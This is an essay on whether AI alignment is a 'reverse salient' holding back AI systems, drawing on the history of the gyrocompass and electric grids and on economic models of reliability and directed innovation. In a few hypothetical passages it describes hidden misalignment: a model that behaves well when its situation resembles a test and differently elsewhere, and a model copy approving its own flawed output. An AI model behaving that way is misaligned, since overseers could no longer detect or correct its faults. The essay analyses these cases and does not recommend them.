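# Is Alignment a Reverse Salient That Holds Back the Advance of AI Systems?

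## What a reverse salient is and what it would mean for alignment to be one

A reverse salient is a part of a technological system that has fallen behind the other parts and keeps the whole system from reaching its builders' goals. The historian Thomas P. Hughes introduced the term in 1976 and developed it in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electric light and power. Hughes argued that because the lagging part limits the system, it attracts inventors, engineers and money, so as a system grows, its weak parts tend to get fixed. Others, including the management scholar Ethan Mollick, have since applied the term to artificial intelligence. If alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, is a reverse salient, developers who want more capable and more widely used systems will have to solve it along the way, but if AI systems can advance without a solution,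 commercial incentives will not bring enough effort, and someone will have to supply that effort by other means.

### The ship's compass

Hughes came to the idea through ships. Earlier accounts of the American inventor Elmer Sperry treated the gyrocompass as one in a string of unrelated inventions. While writing Sperry's biography, Hughes began to see the ship as a system and the compass as one component of it, as he recalled in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991). From the mid-nineteenth century, steam engines replaced sails, iron hulls replaced wooden ones, and ships gained electric motors and lights. A magnetic compass lines up with whatever field surrounds it. The hull and motors now added their own fields to the earth's, so the same compass fell behind as the rest of the ship changed.

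As guns gained range, the fault became more serious, because an error that hardly mattered at close quarters could make a whole broadside miss from far away. A bearing that is wrong by one degree puts a shell about 17 yards wide of a target at 1,000 yards, and about 175 yards wide at 10,000.

Shipbuilders tried to keep using the magnetic compass by changing the ship around it. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1911) describes chart houses, bridge rails and instruments made of brass, which does not disturb a compass needle. This was a workaround, a way to keep a system growing while the lagging part stays uncorrected, but it did not work everywhere. According to the article, even with every feasible precaution, nobody had got a magnetic compass to work satisfactorily in a submarine, in a battleship's central station or in its conning tower, the armoured post from which officers steer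 in battle.

The solution was to find north without magnetism. A gyrocompass contains a fast-spinning wheel. Gravity and the earth's rotation together turn the wheel's axle toward true north, and nearby iron doesn't affect it. An arms race funded the work, and Sperry was neither the only person doing it nor the first. Sherwood (2023), in *Anschütz-Kaempfe Invents the First Practical Gyrocompass*, credits Hermann Anschütz-Kaempfe of Kiel, Germany, with a practical model in 1906. Sperry's version was tested on the battleship USS Delaware, and Sperry Marine's company history dates the first production unit, on USS Utah, to 13 November 1911. Another trial, on USS Drayton, led to a pointer for target bearings, and Sperry's company later built systems that directed a ship's whole battery of guns.

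Hughes turned this into a general model. People deliberately improve some components of a system, which unintentionally causes others to malfunction, and inventors who monitor the system try to fix the malfunctions. These opportunities end only when the system stops changing. Sperry also found that established manufacturers seldom made something new if it meant giving up a product line in which they had invested skill and capital, so several times he had to create the firm as well as the device.

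### Systems, lags and critical problems

A technological system, in this sense, includes much more than machinery. Joerges (1999), in *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems*, quotes the definition from Hughes that later scholars have repeated most. Under that definition, a system's components include transformers and transmission lines, but also manufacturing firms, investment banks, university research programmes, regulatory laws and coal mines. System builders are the inventors, engineers, managers and financiers who direct the system's growth and set its goals. For AI, the system would include chips, data centres and models, the companies that train the models, the businesses that build products on them, and the people who check what the models produce.

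Joerges complains that scholars in the field hardly ever define "system" and rely on the everyday sense of the word. The definition matters for AI because an analyst who counts only the model as the system will find different lags from one who also counts the human checkers.

The name "reverse salient" comes from the First World War. In an interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes remembered a college teacher describing a German bulge into the French line at Verdun, which the French then concentrated on straightening. The military history is a little doubtful. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, looked for other uses of the phrase and found hundreds of references, all to Hughes. Shields also points out that *Networks of Power* attributes the fixation on Verdun to the Germans rather than the French. Hughes wanted the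 image of a long, uneven front that moves forward in some places and falls back in others.

That is why Hughes preferred "reverse salient" to "bottleneck", which seemed to him too rigid and too simple. For example, every factory production line has a narrowest point, but an owner who doesn't want to make more has no reason to widen it. The narrow point becomes a reverse salient when the owner wants more output than it allows.

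The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg had described something closer in *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969). He asked why firms look for improvements in one place rather than another, given that the wish to cut costs is always present and doesn't favour any particular place. His answer was technical imbalance, in which one part of an interlocking process improves but the parts around it prevent anyone from using the improvement in full. Faster car engines, for example, made better brakes urgent. In 1900 Frederick W. Taylor and associates exhibited cutting tools made of a new alloy, high-speed steel, that took heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Existing machine tools could neither stand the strain nor run fast enough, so manufacturers eventually redesigned the machines' frames, drives and controls.

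An imbalance of this sort is between machine parts, and competent mechanics will readily notice it. But a reverse salient can also be a lack of financing or a local government's opposition, and the people involved may disagree about what it is. In practice the two ideas overlap. One of Hughes's examples, an Apple Macintosh that was more advanced than the software for it, would be an equally good example of Rosenberg's idea.

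Before anyone can work on a lag, somebody has to turn it into a critical problem, which is a definite problem that engineers or organisers can try to solve. Shields would reserve "critical problem" for technical matters and use "reverse salient" for the wider set of difficulties. That seems too narrow, since the question of who would manufacture the gyrocompass was as definite as any question about its bearings. Mulder (2010), in *Systems Approach*, calls a reverse salient a vaguely defined set of nuisances, which people may interpret in different ways and restate as different problems. For example, "keep iron away from the needle" and "find north without a needle" both restated the same trouble on the same ships, but only the second led to a compass that worked below decks.

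Mulder's own case is the Dutch polders, low-lying land that canals, levees and pumps keep dry. In the nineteenth century the lag was poor control of the water level, because farmers needed better control to raise yields. One way to restate this lag was as a need for mechanical pumping. Later, engineers tried to keep the windmills competitive by adding auxiliary power, improving the sails and using the mills to generate electricity as well. Cheap energy, more expensive labour and a failed experiment in 1968 ended these efforts.

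### A lag exists only relative to a goal

Donald MacKenzie's 1987 study of missile guidance, for which he interviewed the engineers, shows how much a technology depends on what its builders want. According to Hughes's summary, Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued the greatest possible accuracy, and its members believed that its history had biased it toward accuracy, sometimes at the expense of reliability and cost. Other laboratories and manufacturers, working with government agencies, settled on guidance technology that put reliability and cost first.

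Suppose both groups had looked at the same gyroscope, which drifted slightly but was cheap and seldom broke down. Draper's laboratory would have considered the drift the problem holding the missile back, but a manufacturer ordered to deliver something cheap and dependable would have considered the gyroscope good enough and looked for the lag elsewhere. Goals also change. MacKenzie found that military objectives shaped missile accuracy and that growing accuracy in turn shaped the objectives, so an improvement in one part could create a new demand.

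The same is true of AI. A company that sells a drafting assistant to lawyers who read every line can tolerate errors that would ruin a company whose product is meant to file the documents overnight, unsupervised. Whether alignment holds AI back depends on which builders we mean and what they are trying to achieve. Developers, investors and governments may give different answers, and those answers may change as the models improve.

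### Hindsight and how to test the claim

Critics can fairly object that reverse salients are too easy to find in hindsight. Once the gyrocompass exists, anyone can look back and identify the lag it fixed. Lags that nobody fixed, or that turned out not to matter, lead to fewer inventions and attract fewer historians. Hughes repeats a related warning from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's study of early bicycles that contemporaries could not tell which of the rival designs would survive.

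Shields reports a different doubt from the historian Shannon Brown, who studied the United States Army's adoption of electrical technology and found that the hindrances were administrative. They reflected the preferences of individual officers, which Brown thought entirely rational in their military setting, so what looks like a lag may have been a decision.

The compass example stands up to these objections fairly well. The U.S. Naval Institute article describes a difficulty many years old, and shipyards built bridge rails of brass because of it, so historians did not invent the problem later. Still, the article appeared in September 1911, five years after Anschütz-Kaempfe's compass, so it cannot show by itself that navies had identified the problem before anyone had a solution.

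In a 1985 American Heritage interview, Hughes named a reverse salient that was still uncorrected, the disposal of waste from nuclear power plants. American reactors have kept running in the four decades since, with much of their spent fuel stored on site. So even a well-chosen reverse salient that everyone recognises can remain uncorrected indefinitely while the system continues to operate.

Shields proposes four conditions to make the idea stricter. The system must be expanding; people able to address the lag must have identified it or be able to identify it; the lag must block an important goal, so that nobody can bypass it without giving up the goal; and the lag must be specific to this system, which rules out a general shortage of capital. The third condition matters most because it distinguishes a part that is merely bad from one that holds the others back.

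For a system that is still growing, anyone who claims that a part is a reverse salient also has to commit to the claim in advance, so that it can be tested. They have to state the goal in the builders' own terms, name the lagging part and a measure for it, and predict how the lag will hold the builders back, such as by delaying a release or making customers refuse to adopt a use. If the builders reach the goal while the part is no better than it was, it was not a reverse salient. If they miss the goal because they lack chips or electricity, something else was holding them back. Growth alone is weak evidence against the claim, because a system can grow quickly and still fall short of what its builders want. Spending on the lagging part is weak evidence for it, since a company may pay for safety research because its staff believe in it or because it fears regulation, even if the lag doesn't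 limit its product.

### Alignment, reliability and control

People who discuss whether AI is "safe enough" often conflate alignment, reliability and control. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system does a task correctly, as distinct from whether it can do the task at all. Control is people's ability to limit, correct or stop what the system does.

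Alignment, reliability and control are separate properties, even in ordinary cases. An AI agent that tries to book the flight its user asked for, but gets the date wrong one time in ten, is aligned but unreliable. An agent that always gets the date right but steers travellers to an airline they would not have chosen is reliable at booking and misaligned with its users, though it may be perfectly aligned with the developer if the developer takes a commission from the airline. Either agent is under control to the extent that a person can see the booking and cancel it before the money leaves the account.

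By these definitions, the ship's compass is a case of poor reliability, since a compass has no aims that could be wrong. This limits the comparison with alignment. Evidence that builders work hard to correct unreliable parts is mainly about reliability, and it bears on alignment only if the same work improves both.

Whether builders can see a fault matters as much as what kind of fault it is. A visible failure is one that users or developers notice in ordinary use and that causes them problems, such as a program that crashes because the model called a function that does not exist, or a wrong answer that makes a customer leave. Gunners with a bad compass had visible failures, since they could watch the shells miss. Hidden misalignment consists of unintended aims or habits that do not show in ordinary use or in standard tests. If a model behaved well whenever its situation resembled a test,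 and differently elsewhere, its developers would see no failures to correct, and it might even sell better than a clumsier, more honest rival.

Hidden misalignment is a hard case for the definition of a reverse salient. Shields requires that people can identify the lag, so a defect nobody can detect does not qualify, however much damage it does later. Mulder allows a reverse salient to be "slumbering". This more permissive reading is more useful for AI, because it treats whether people recognize the lag as a question to investigate in each case.

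### Five questions

Hughes did not set out this account as a procedure. Rearranged as one, it comes to five questions that apply to an electric grid as well as to a language model:

1. Does the lag limit what the system's builders want?
2. Do they recognise it?
3. Can somebody restate it as a critical problem, definite enough to work on?
4. Do people and money follow?
5. Do the builders correct the lag, remove it by adopting a new kind of system, or work around it?

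The process can break down at any of these steps. Some harm falls on people other than the builder and its customers. That harm doesn't add to the builder's costs, so a defect can be grave without limiting anything the builder wants. Hidden misalignment may never be recognized. Even when everyone acknowledges a lag, they may fail to restate it, and Mulder suggests that alternative systems may gain from that failure. Funding depends on someone with money wanting the goal badly enough. Navies in an arms race wanted the gyrocompass that badly, and it is doubtful that merchant shipping would have paid for it as soon.

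A reverse salient can end in different ways. Hughes called inventions that correct the lag within the existing system "conservative". If none of them works, a radical invention may create a competing system, as when alternating current displaced Edison's direct current. Sometimes builders give up. Rosenberg recounts how sixteenth-century armourers tried to keep pace with firearms until a nobleman's armour weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces. By the middle of the next century, infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

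A workaround is hard to tell apart from a lowered goal. A company might set out to sell an AI agent that works unattended but end up selling one that needs a clerk to approve every action. It has worked around the lag if its goal was to grow and the clerk costs little enough for it to grow as planned. But if the goal was to do without the clerk, the lag is still holding the company back, however many agents it sells.

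## When a lagging part limits the whole and attracts inventors

When a clerk has to approve an AI agent's every action, one weak part is limiting the whole system. How much it limits the system depends on how the parts combine. In some systems a strong part can make up for a weak one, while in others the extra strength is wasted. Economists have models of both cases, which also suggest when inventors will work on the weak part.

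### Steps that multiply

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components. It exploded in 1986 because cold weather at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used the disaster as the model for any production in which a mistake in one task can ruin the product.

Suppose a product takes n tasks. Kremer gives each task a quality q, which is the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive that task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the job perfectly 95% of the time and wreck the product the other 5%. Expected output is then

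E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. The part in brackets is the one that matters here. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole job succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time. So a difference that hardly anyone would notice in a single step separates a product that usually fails from one that usually works.

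Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality within a job, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. And since no q can exceed 1, the whole can't do better than its worst step. If a job has 99 steps that each work 99.9% of the time and one step, the reverse salient, that works half the time, the job succeeds 45% of the time. Perfecting the 99 good steps would raise that only to 50%, while bringing the bad step up to the standard of the others would raise it to 90%.

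Mistakes waste less work if somebody catches them early. Kremer describes a variant in which workers do the tasks in sequence and stop when they notice a defect. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. In the 100-step job, where each step succeeds 99% of the time, each good product takes 273 steps of work on average if nobody can spot a mistake until the end, because most attempts are thrown away. If workers discard a faulty piece at once, it takes 173 steps, and if they can redo just the step that failed, it takes 101. If nobody can spot the mistake even at the end, 63 of every 100 customers get a faulty product.

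Hidden misalignment doesn't fit this pattern, because the multiplication assumes that steps fail independently. Suppose an AI model has a single unintended aim, triggered by a situation that arises in one job out of 100. Then 99% of jobs succeed no matter how many steps they have, so the fault barely limits the product. But redoing the step will probably produce the same result, since the model and the situation are the same, and a second copy of the model may approve it. Hidden misalignment may therefore limit long jobs far less than ordinary unreliability does, yet be harder to catch by checking.

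### The half-life of an AI agent

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to AI agents. The research organisation METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, however far it has already got. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

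This gives a formula for the horizon at any other success rate p:

T(p) = T(50%) × ln p / ln 0.5

An agent with an eight-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 155 minutes at 80% and 7 minutes at 99%. A customer who can accept only one failure in 100 can therefore trust it with a seven-minute task rather than a day's work. Ord calculated that if horizons kept doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

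Ord's explanation for the pattern is essentially Kremer's. A long task contains many subtasks, failing any one means failing the whole task, and the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, has a second number, k, that allows the hazard to fall as a task goes on (k below 1) or to rise (k above 1). For every AI model the best estimate of k was below 1, and most were around 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37. The formula then becomes T(p) = T(50%) × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k), and the horizons at high success rates shrink a good deal further:

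| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 155 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 90% | 73 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

On tasks longer than the 50% horizon, the correction raises the agent's estimated chance of success, from 25% to 35% for a 16-hour task.

The bottom row is only a rough estimate. METR fits another curve, the log-logistic, which matches the data slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. Ord concluded that horizons at 99%, a standard that much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

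It is also unclear whether the hazard falls during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour, the other half have a half-life of ten hours, and the hazard within each task is constant. The agent will complete 72% of one-hour tasks. If the overall hazard were constant too, it would complete 51% of two-hour tasks, but it completes 56%, because most of the successes are on the easier kind. The overall hazard therefore seems to decline, although it is constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no Weibull or log-logistic curve of this sort, however well measured, can rule out even a hazard that rises within each task.

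Zhao also tested the assumption behind multiplying success rates, that steps stay equally hard when a task gets longer. Each task was a chain of simple sums, each using the result of the one before, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao gave 100 such chains to the small open model Qwen3-8B, eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the 24-step version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the 48-step version. On another small model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 cut success on the first 48 steps by about 31 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. Both models are much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, but at least for these two, success rates measured on short tasks would overstate success on long ones.

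Finally, a 50% horizon mixes capability with reliability. An agent might succeed at every task half the time, or always succeed at half the tasks and never at the rest. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) that when METR ran an agent on the same task several times, the results were unanimous in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of what looks like unreliability is therefore probably inability, which is easier to manage because users can learn which tasks not to delegate.

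### When a strength can make up for a weakness

Kremer's tasks all count in the same way, as do Ord's minutes. Capability and reliability are different things, and a customer may accept less of one in return for more of the other. Economists express how easily this works as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits the whole, and if it is above 1, plenty of one input largely makes up for a shortage of the other. The usual formula, with equal weights for capability C and reliability R, is

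Y = (½ C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ R^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is the value of the output. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, use a function of the same form to combine clean and dirty energy.

Start with both inputs at 1, so that output is also 1. Now let capability rise tenfold while reliability stays where it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises only to 1.8, and however far capability goes it can never pass 2. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to 4.3 and has no ceiling. The difference becomes even plainer when a company has to decide what to improve next:

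| Elasticity | Capability 10, reliability 1 | Then double capability | Or double reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

With the low elasticity, doubling capability adds almost nothing to output, while doubling reliability nearly doubles it. With the high elasticity, the company gains more by continuing to improve capability, which is already ahead.

These numbers are only illustrations, since reliability has no natural units and the right elasticity for AI surely varies with the use. A programmer who runs a set of tests on everything the model writes can make good use of a highly capable but unreliable model, because a wrong program wastes a few minutes and a right one may save a week. But for an agent that pays a company's invoices overnight, being able to handle more complicated invoices does not make up for sending money to the wrong account.

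The elasticity also depends on how much of the economy one looks at. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, which models why some countries are much richer than others, treats inputs as complements and consumer goods as close substitutes. A problem at one point in a production chain can therefore reduce output a lot, but people switch easily between finished goods. Similarly, poor reliability might make every unattended AI product unsellable, but developers could still grow quickly by selling products that people supervise.

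### Measuring the gap

Hughes described lags without measuring them. Dedehayir and Mäkinen (2008), in *Dynamics of reverse salience as technological performance gap*, proposed measuring a lag as the performance the leading part offers minus the performance the lagging part uses. They tried this on personal computers from 1996 to 2006, comparing games with the chips that ran them. They compared processors' clock speeds with the minimum processor speeds that games required, both in megahertz, and did the same for graphics chips using megabytes of graphics memory. They collected 161 data points for processors and more than 1,200 for the games.

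Games trailed both processors and graphics chips throughout the period. The gap with processors widened until 2003, reaching as much as 2,300 megahertz, and then narrowed, while the gap with graphics chips kept widening.

Whether games were holding anything back is less clear. A publisher who raises a game's minimum requirement loses every customer with an older computer, and Dedehayir and Mäkinen think it fairly plausible that publishers deliberately held back demanding games until enough people owned the hardware. In that case the gap reflects a sensible sales decision. They also point out that chips may have kept improving whether or not games kept up. Measuring the gap by subtraction is another problem. If graphics memory goes from 8 to 16 megabytes while games go from needing 4 to 8, the gap doubles, although the games still use half of what the chips offer.

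The reliability of AI agents has something like a common unit, because the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon are both lengths of task. But subtracting one from the other is still misleading. If the hazard of failure is constant, an agent whose 50% horizon rises from eight hours to 16 has a 99% horizon that rises from 7 minutes to 14. The gap in hours doubles even though the agent fails half as often per hour of work. The ratio of the two horizons would be a better measure, but at 99% it depends mostly on which curve one chooses to relate success to task length.

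Alignment and capability have no common unit. To calculate a gap between them, someone would have to state how much alignment a given level of capability requires, as publishers stated how many megahertz a game needed. Developers can count how often a model breaks a rule in a test, but that count does not convert into hours of task length. Hidden misalignment would not show up in the count, so the measured gap could be zero even if a real gap existed.

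### Why a lag attracts inventors

Rosenberg called a technical imbalance, like the one between high-speed steel and the old machine tools, a "focusing device" because it directs inventors to one of the many improvements they could make.

In Kremer's model, inventors have more reason to fix a weak step as the other steps improve. An inventor might, for example, be able to raise the success rate of one step in a ten-step job from 50% to 99%. If the other nine steps each work 90% of the time, the invention adds 19 percentage points to the job's success rate. If they each work 99% of the time, it adds 45 points. Progress in the other steps more than doubles the value of fixing the weak one, even though the weak step has not changed. Much the same happened with the magnetic compass as guns gained range.

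Whether the extra value reaches the inventor depends on markets. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two forces that decide where profit-seeking research goes. The price effect favours the scarce input, because scarcity raises its price and so makes an invention that helps it go further more valuable. The market-size effect favours the abundant input, because an invention that improves something widely used has more buyers. The elasticity of substitution between the two inputs determines how strong each effect is.

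A simplified version of the argument shows why 1 is the dividing line. In the formula above, the price of reliability relative to capability is (R/C)^(−1/σ), and the relative size of its market is R/C. Multiplying the two gives the relative reward for improving reliability by 1%:

(R/C)^((σ−1)/σ)

In the example with capability at 10 and reliability at 1, an elasticity of 0.5 makes reliability 100 times as expensive as capability. Its market is a tenth of the size, so improving it pays ten times as much as improving capability. With an elasticity of 2, reliability is only about three times as expensive and its market is the same tenth, so improving it pays about a third as much. At exactly 1, the price and market-size effects cancel. Research therefore goes to the lagging input when the elasticity is below 1, as Hughes would expect, and to the leading input when it is above 1, which widens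 the gap. Lecture notes for MIT's *14.452 Economic Growth* describe the market-size effect as often the more powerful of the two.

This argument assumes that a 1% improvement takes as much research in reliability as in capability. Acemoglu and his colleagues drop that assumption in their model of energy, where scientists may be more likely to succeed in one sector than in the other. If progress on reliability took ten times as much research as progress on capability, the tenfold advantage in the example would disappear, and the lag would attract no more effort than anything else, even if everyone recognised it and wanted to fix it.

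Improving a lagging part also makes progress in the other parts more valuable. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling capability from 10 to 20 adds about 0.09 to output when reliability is 1 and about 0.30 when reliability is 2. A developer who solves a reliability problem therefore has more reason to build a more capable model, which may bring new problems.

Economists have long disagreed about whether scarcity encourages invention. In standard growth models, a larger supply of labour encourages technological progress. But according to the Habakkuk hypothesis in economic history, progress was faster in the nineteenth-century United States than in Britain because American labour was scarce. *Factor-Biased Technological Change* (Langlois, 2009) reprints the abstract of a paper in which Acemoglu describes this conflict.

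There is better evidence that inventors respond to prices. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), who found that innovation made air conditioners cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, and more energy efficient after oil prices rose. Popp (2002) found a similar effect of energy prices on patents for energy-saving inventions from 1970 to 1994. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews later work and finds ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. Energy is a favourable case, though, because it has a price that users see on their electricity bills, and hidden misalignment has no such price.

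### When a lag attracts nobody

**The harm falls on others.** In the energy model, firms produce with clean or dirty inputs, and the dirty ones damage the environment. This damage hurts households but does not affect the firms' production. However bad it gets, no input becomes scarce, no price rises, and scientists have no reason to change what they work on. Dirty technology starts out ahead and has the larger market, so research keeps going into it. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the economy heads for disaster without intervention.

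They find that a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean research can prevent this. The tax reduces today's emissions, and the subsidies redirect research. If clean and dirty inputs substitute for each other easily enough, the intervention can be temporary, because researchers will choose clean technology on their own once it is good enough. If they substitute less easily, the intervention has to be permanent, and if they are complements, only ending long-run growth avoids disaster. Waiting makes the problem worse in any case, because the gap between the technologies grows.

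The same reasoning applies to an AI fault that hurts outsiders. Suppose a fault costs the developer $2 million and other people $50 million, and correcting it would cost $10 million. The correction would save society about five times what it costs, but the developer would lose $8 million by making it. Liability law could shift some of the outsiders' loss onto the developer, though this is harder to design than a carbon tax because the harm from an AI fault is harder to measure than a tonne of carbon dioxide.

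**Nobody can measure progress.** In Kremer's model, when employers can't observe skill perfectly, they match good workers with bad ones. Part of the gain from one worker's training then goes to other people, so workers train too little. Training also pays less when other workers haven't trained, so small differences between countries can grow into large ones. Similarly, if AI buyers can't tell a well-aligned model from one that only behaves well in demonstrations, they won't pay extra for alignment, and a developer that spends money on it will have higher costs but no extra revenue. Researchers also can't build on a method if they don't know whether it worked.

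**The inventor can't keep the gain.** In the energy model, a scientist who succeeds gets a one-period patent. Without some such reward, the price and market-size effects would not influence research. A safety technique might cost $10 million to develop, save each of five companies $4 million, and be easy to copy once public. Together the companies would gain $20 million, but none would pay for it alone. They could share the cost if competition law allowed it. A company could also keep the technique secret and sell a better product, but that works only if customers can tell the product is better.

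**A cheap workaround reduces the reward for correcting the lag.** Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks correctly, each failure costs the company $50, and a clerk can check a task for $2 and catches every error. Over 1,000 tasks, the failures would cost $5,000 and the clerk costs $2,000, so the company hires the clerk. A perfectly reliable agent would then save the company only $2,000 instead of $5,000, even though the current agent is no better than before.

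That may change as the system grows, because the company pays for the clerk's work on every task but pays to correct the fault only once. If the correction costs $1 million, the clerk is cheaper up to 500,000 tasks, and fixing the agent is cheaper beyond that. This calculation covers only the errors the clerk can recognise. If the agent also does harm in ways that look like good work, the company never counts those cases as failures, so they give it no reason to fix the agent at any scale.

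## Electric grids: transmission distance, accidents and blackouts

Early electricity companies had a transmission problem that cost them money on every lamp they lit, and safety problems that mostly harmed other people. Both arose in the same cities within a few years of each other, sometimes in the same wires, so their history gives some idea of how much it matters who is hurt by a lag.

### Copper and distance

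In September 1882 Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street station in New York. It supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at 110 volts, and could only serve customers within about a mile.

The limit came from the wires. Power is voltage times current, and a wire wastes power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. Delivering 11 kilowatts at 110 volts takes 100 amps. At 1,100 volts it takes only 10 amps, so the same wire wastes a hundredth as much, or the company can accept the original waste and use a hundredth of the copper. In general,

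copper needed = 4ρ × P × d² / (f × V²)

where P is the power sent, d the distance, V the voltage, f the share of power the company is willing to lose, and ρ a constant for the metal. Distance matters as much as voltage, since sending the same power twice as far takes four times the copper.

By the early 1900s a 142-mile line carried power from Colgate, in the Sierra Nevada, to Oakland at 60,000 volts. Its copper and aluminium conductors were equivalent to about 800 tonnes of copper. Carrying the same power at 220 volts with the same losses would have taken about 60 million tonnes of copper, more than a hundred times what the world's mines produced in 1900.

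Low voltage suited Edison's lamps and made the supply safer, but there was no cheap way to change the voltage of direct current between the station and the lamp. According to *AC vs. DC*, an article in ETHW, an online encyclopedia of engineering history, Edison estimated that lighting Manhattan below Central Park would take 36 stations. Needing so many stations might have been acceptable for a company that sold light only in crowded business districts, but it was a serious limit once companies wanted to serve small towns, run factory motors or use waterfalls far from any city. The president of Edison's company warned that without alternating current the company could not do business in small towns or even mid-sized cities.

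### Repairs, a rival and a converter

Edison first tried to save copper while keeping direct current. Voltage drops along a wire, so lamps at the far end of a district would have been visibly dimmer unless the wires were very thick. Edison's feeder system used separate cables, with no lamps on them, to carry current from the station to several points in the district. Voltage could then fall along the feeders without dimming the lamps, and it had to stay nearly constant only along the short local wires. This cut the copper needed to about an eighth.

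A three-wire system saved more copper. Two generators in series gave 220 volts between the outer wires, while a middle wire allowed lamps to keep running on 110. Doubling the voltage allowed each outer wire to be a quarter of its former size. With a middle wire of the same thickness, the system used 37.5% of the original copper, which agrees with the 62% saving that ETHW reports. But with the same amount of copper as before, a company could reach only about 63% farther. Companies also installed storage batteries near customers, which charged when demand was low and reduced the load on the cables at the evening peak, but did not raise the voltage.

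Mulder describes the critical problem for Edison's side as finding better transmission and small power stations that were cheap to run. George Westinghouse, who had made a fortune from railway equipment, looked for a way to send power at high voltage and deliver it at low voltage.

Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, made this possible. A transformer has two coils of wire on one iron core. The changing current in the first coil produces a voltage in the second, and if the second has ten times as many turns, it has ten times the voltage. A steady current produces no voltage in the second coil, so transformers don't work with direct current.

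Lucien Gaulard and John Gibbs had already built transformers, but they connected them in series, so a change in one customer's load disturbed the others. William Stanley, backed by Westinghouse, connected them in parallel and gave each a closed iron core, which helped regulate its voltage. On 20 March 1886, in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, Stanley raised a generator's 500 volts to 3,000 and then lowered it again. Wires along Main Street fed six more transformers in basements, which lit twenty businesses at 100 volts, according to ETHW's *Alternating Current Electrification, 1886*. By the end of 1887, Westinghouse had 68 alternating-current stations and Edison had 121 direct-current ones.

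Parts of the new system lagged too. It had no good meter until April 1888, when Westinghouse's engineer Oliver Shallenberger developed one, and it had no good motor. The lack of a motor was a commercial problem because Edison's system had made no profit until motors brought it daytime customers. In July 1888 Westinghouse licensed Nikola Tesla's patents on an alternating-current motor, but then ran short of cash and paused development. The contest left the company close to bankruptcy, according to Physics World. Still, by 1895 a large alternating-current plant was running at Niagara Falls.

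Alternating current solved the problem of distance quickly, but direct current lasted for decades in the cities. Substations connected long-distance lines to the existing networks with rotary converters, which turned alternating current into direct current, so companies didn't have to scrap what they had already built. Direct-current motors were generally more efficient at the time, and batteries could keep a substation running through a failure. In 1896 Charles Steinmetz, the leading theorist of alternating current, recommended direct current for any district with enough customers to pay for a substation. Manhattan's last direct-current customer stayed connected until 2007.

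Many people quickly began working on the problem because anyone who solved it could sell electricity where Edison could not. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes how generators, transformers, lamps and motors each attracted many inventors and businesses, who often worked independently. Edison's critical problem did not lead to a way of transmitting electricity over long distances, but he had enough competitors that somebody else worked on a better one.

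### London's parishes

Better machines were not enough in Greater London, which had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations early in the twentieth century, as Hughes recounts. They used ten frequencies, 32 voltages for transmission and 24 for distribution. A Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast, another at the office and a third to read by at home.

Chicago, by contrast, had combined its supply into one system with a few large stations. According to the Corporation for National Research Initiatives, Samuel Insull, who ran the system, encouraged people to use more electricity so that bigger stations could produce it more cheaply and lower prices would attract still more use. London's dozens of small companies could not do the same. Their stations stood idle for more of the day, and Londoners paid more for electricity and used less of it.

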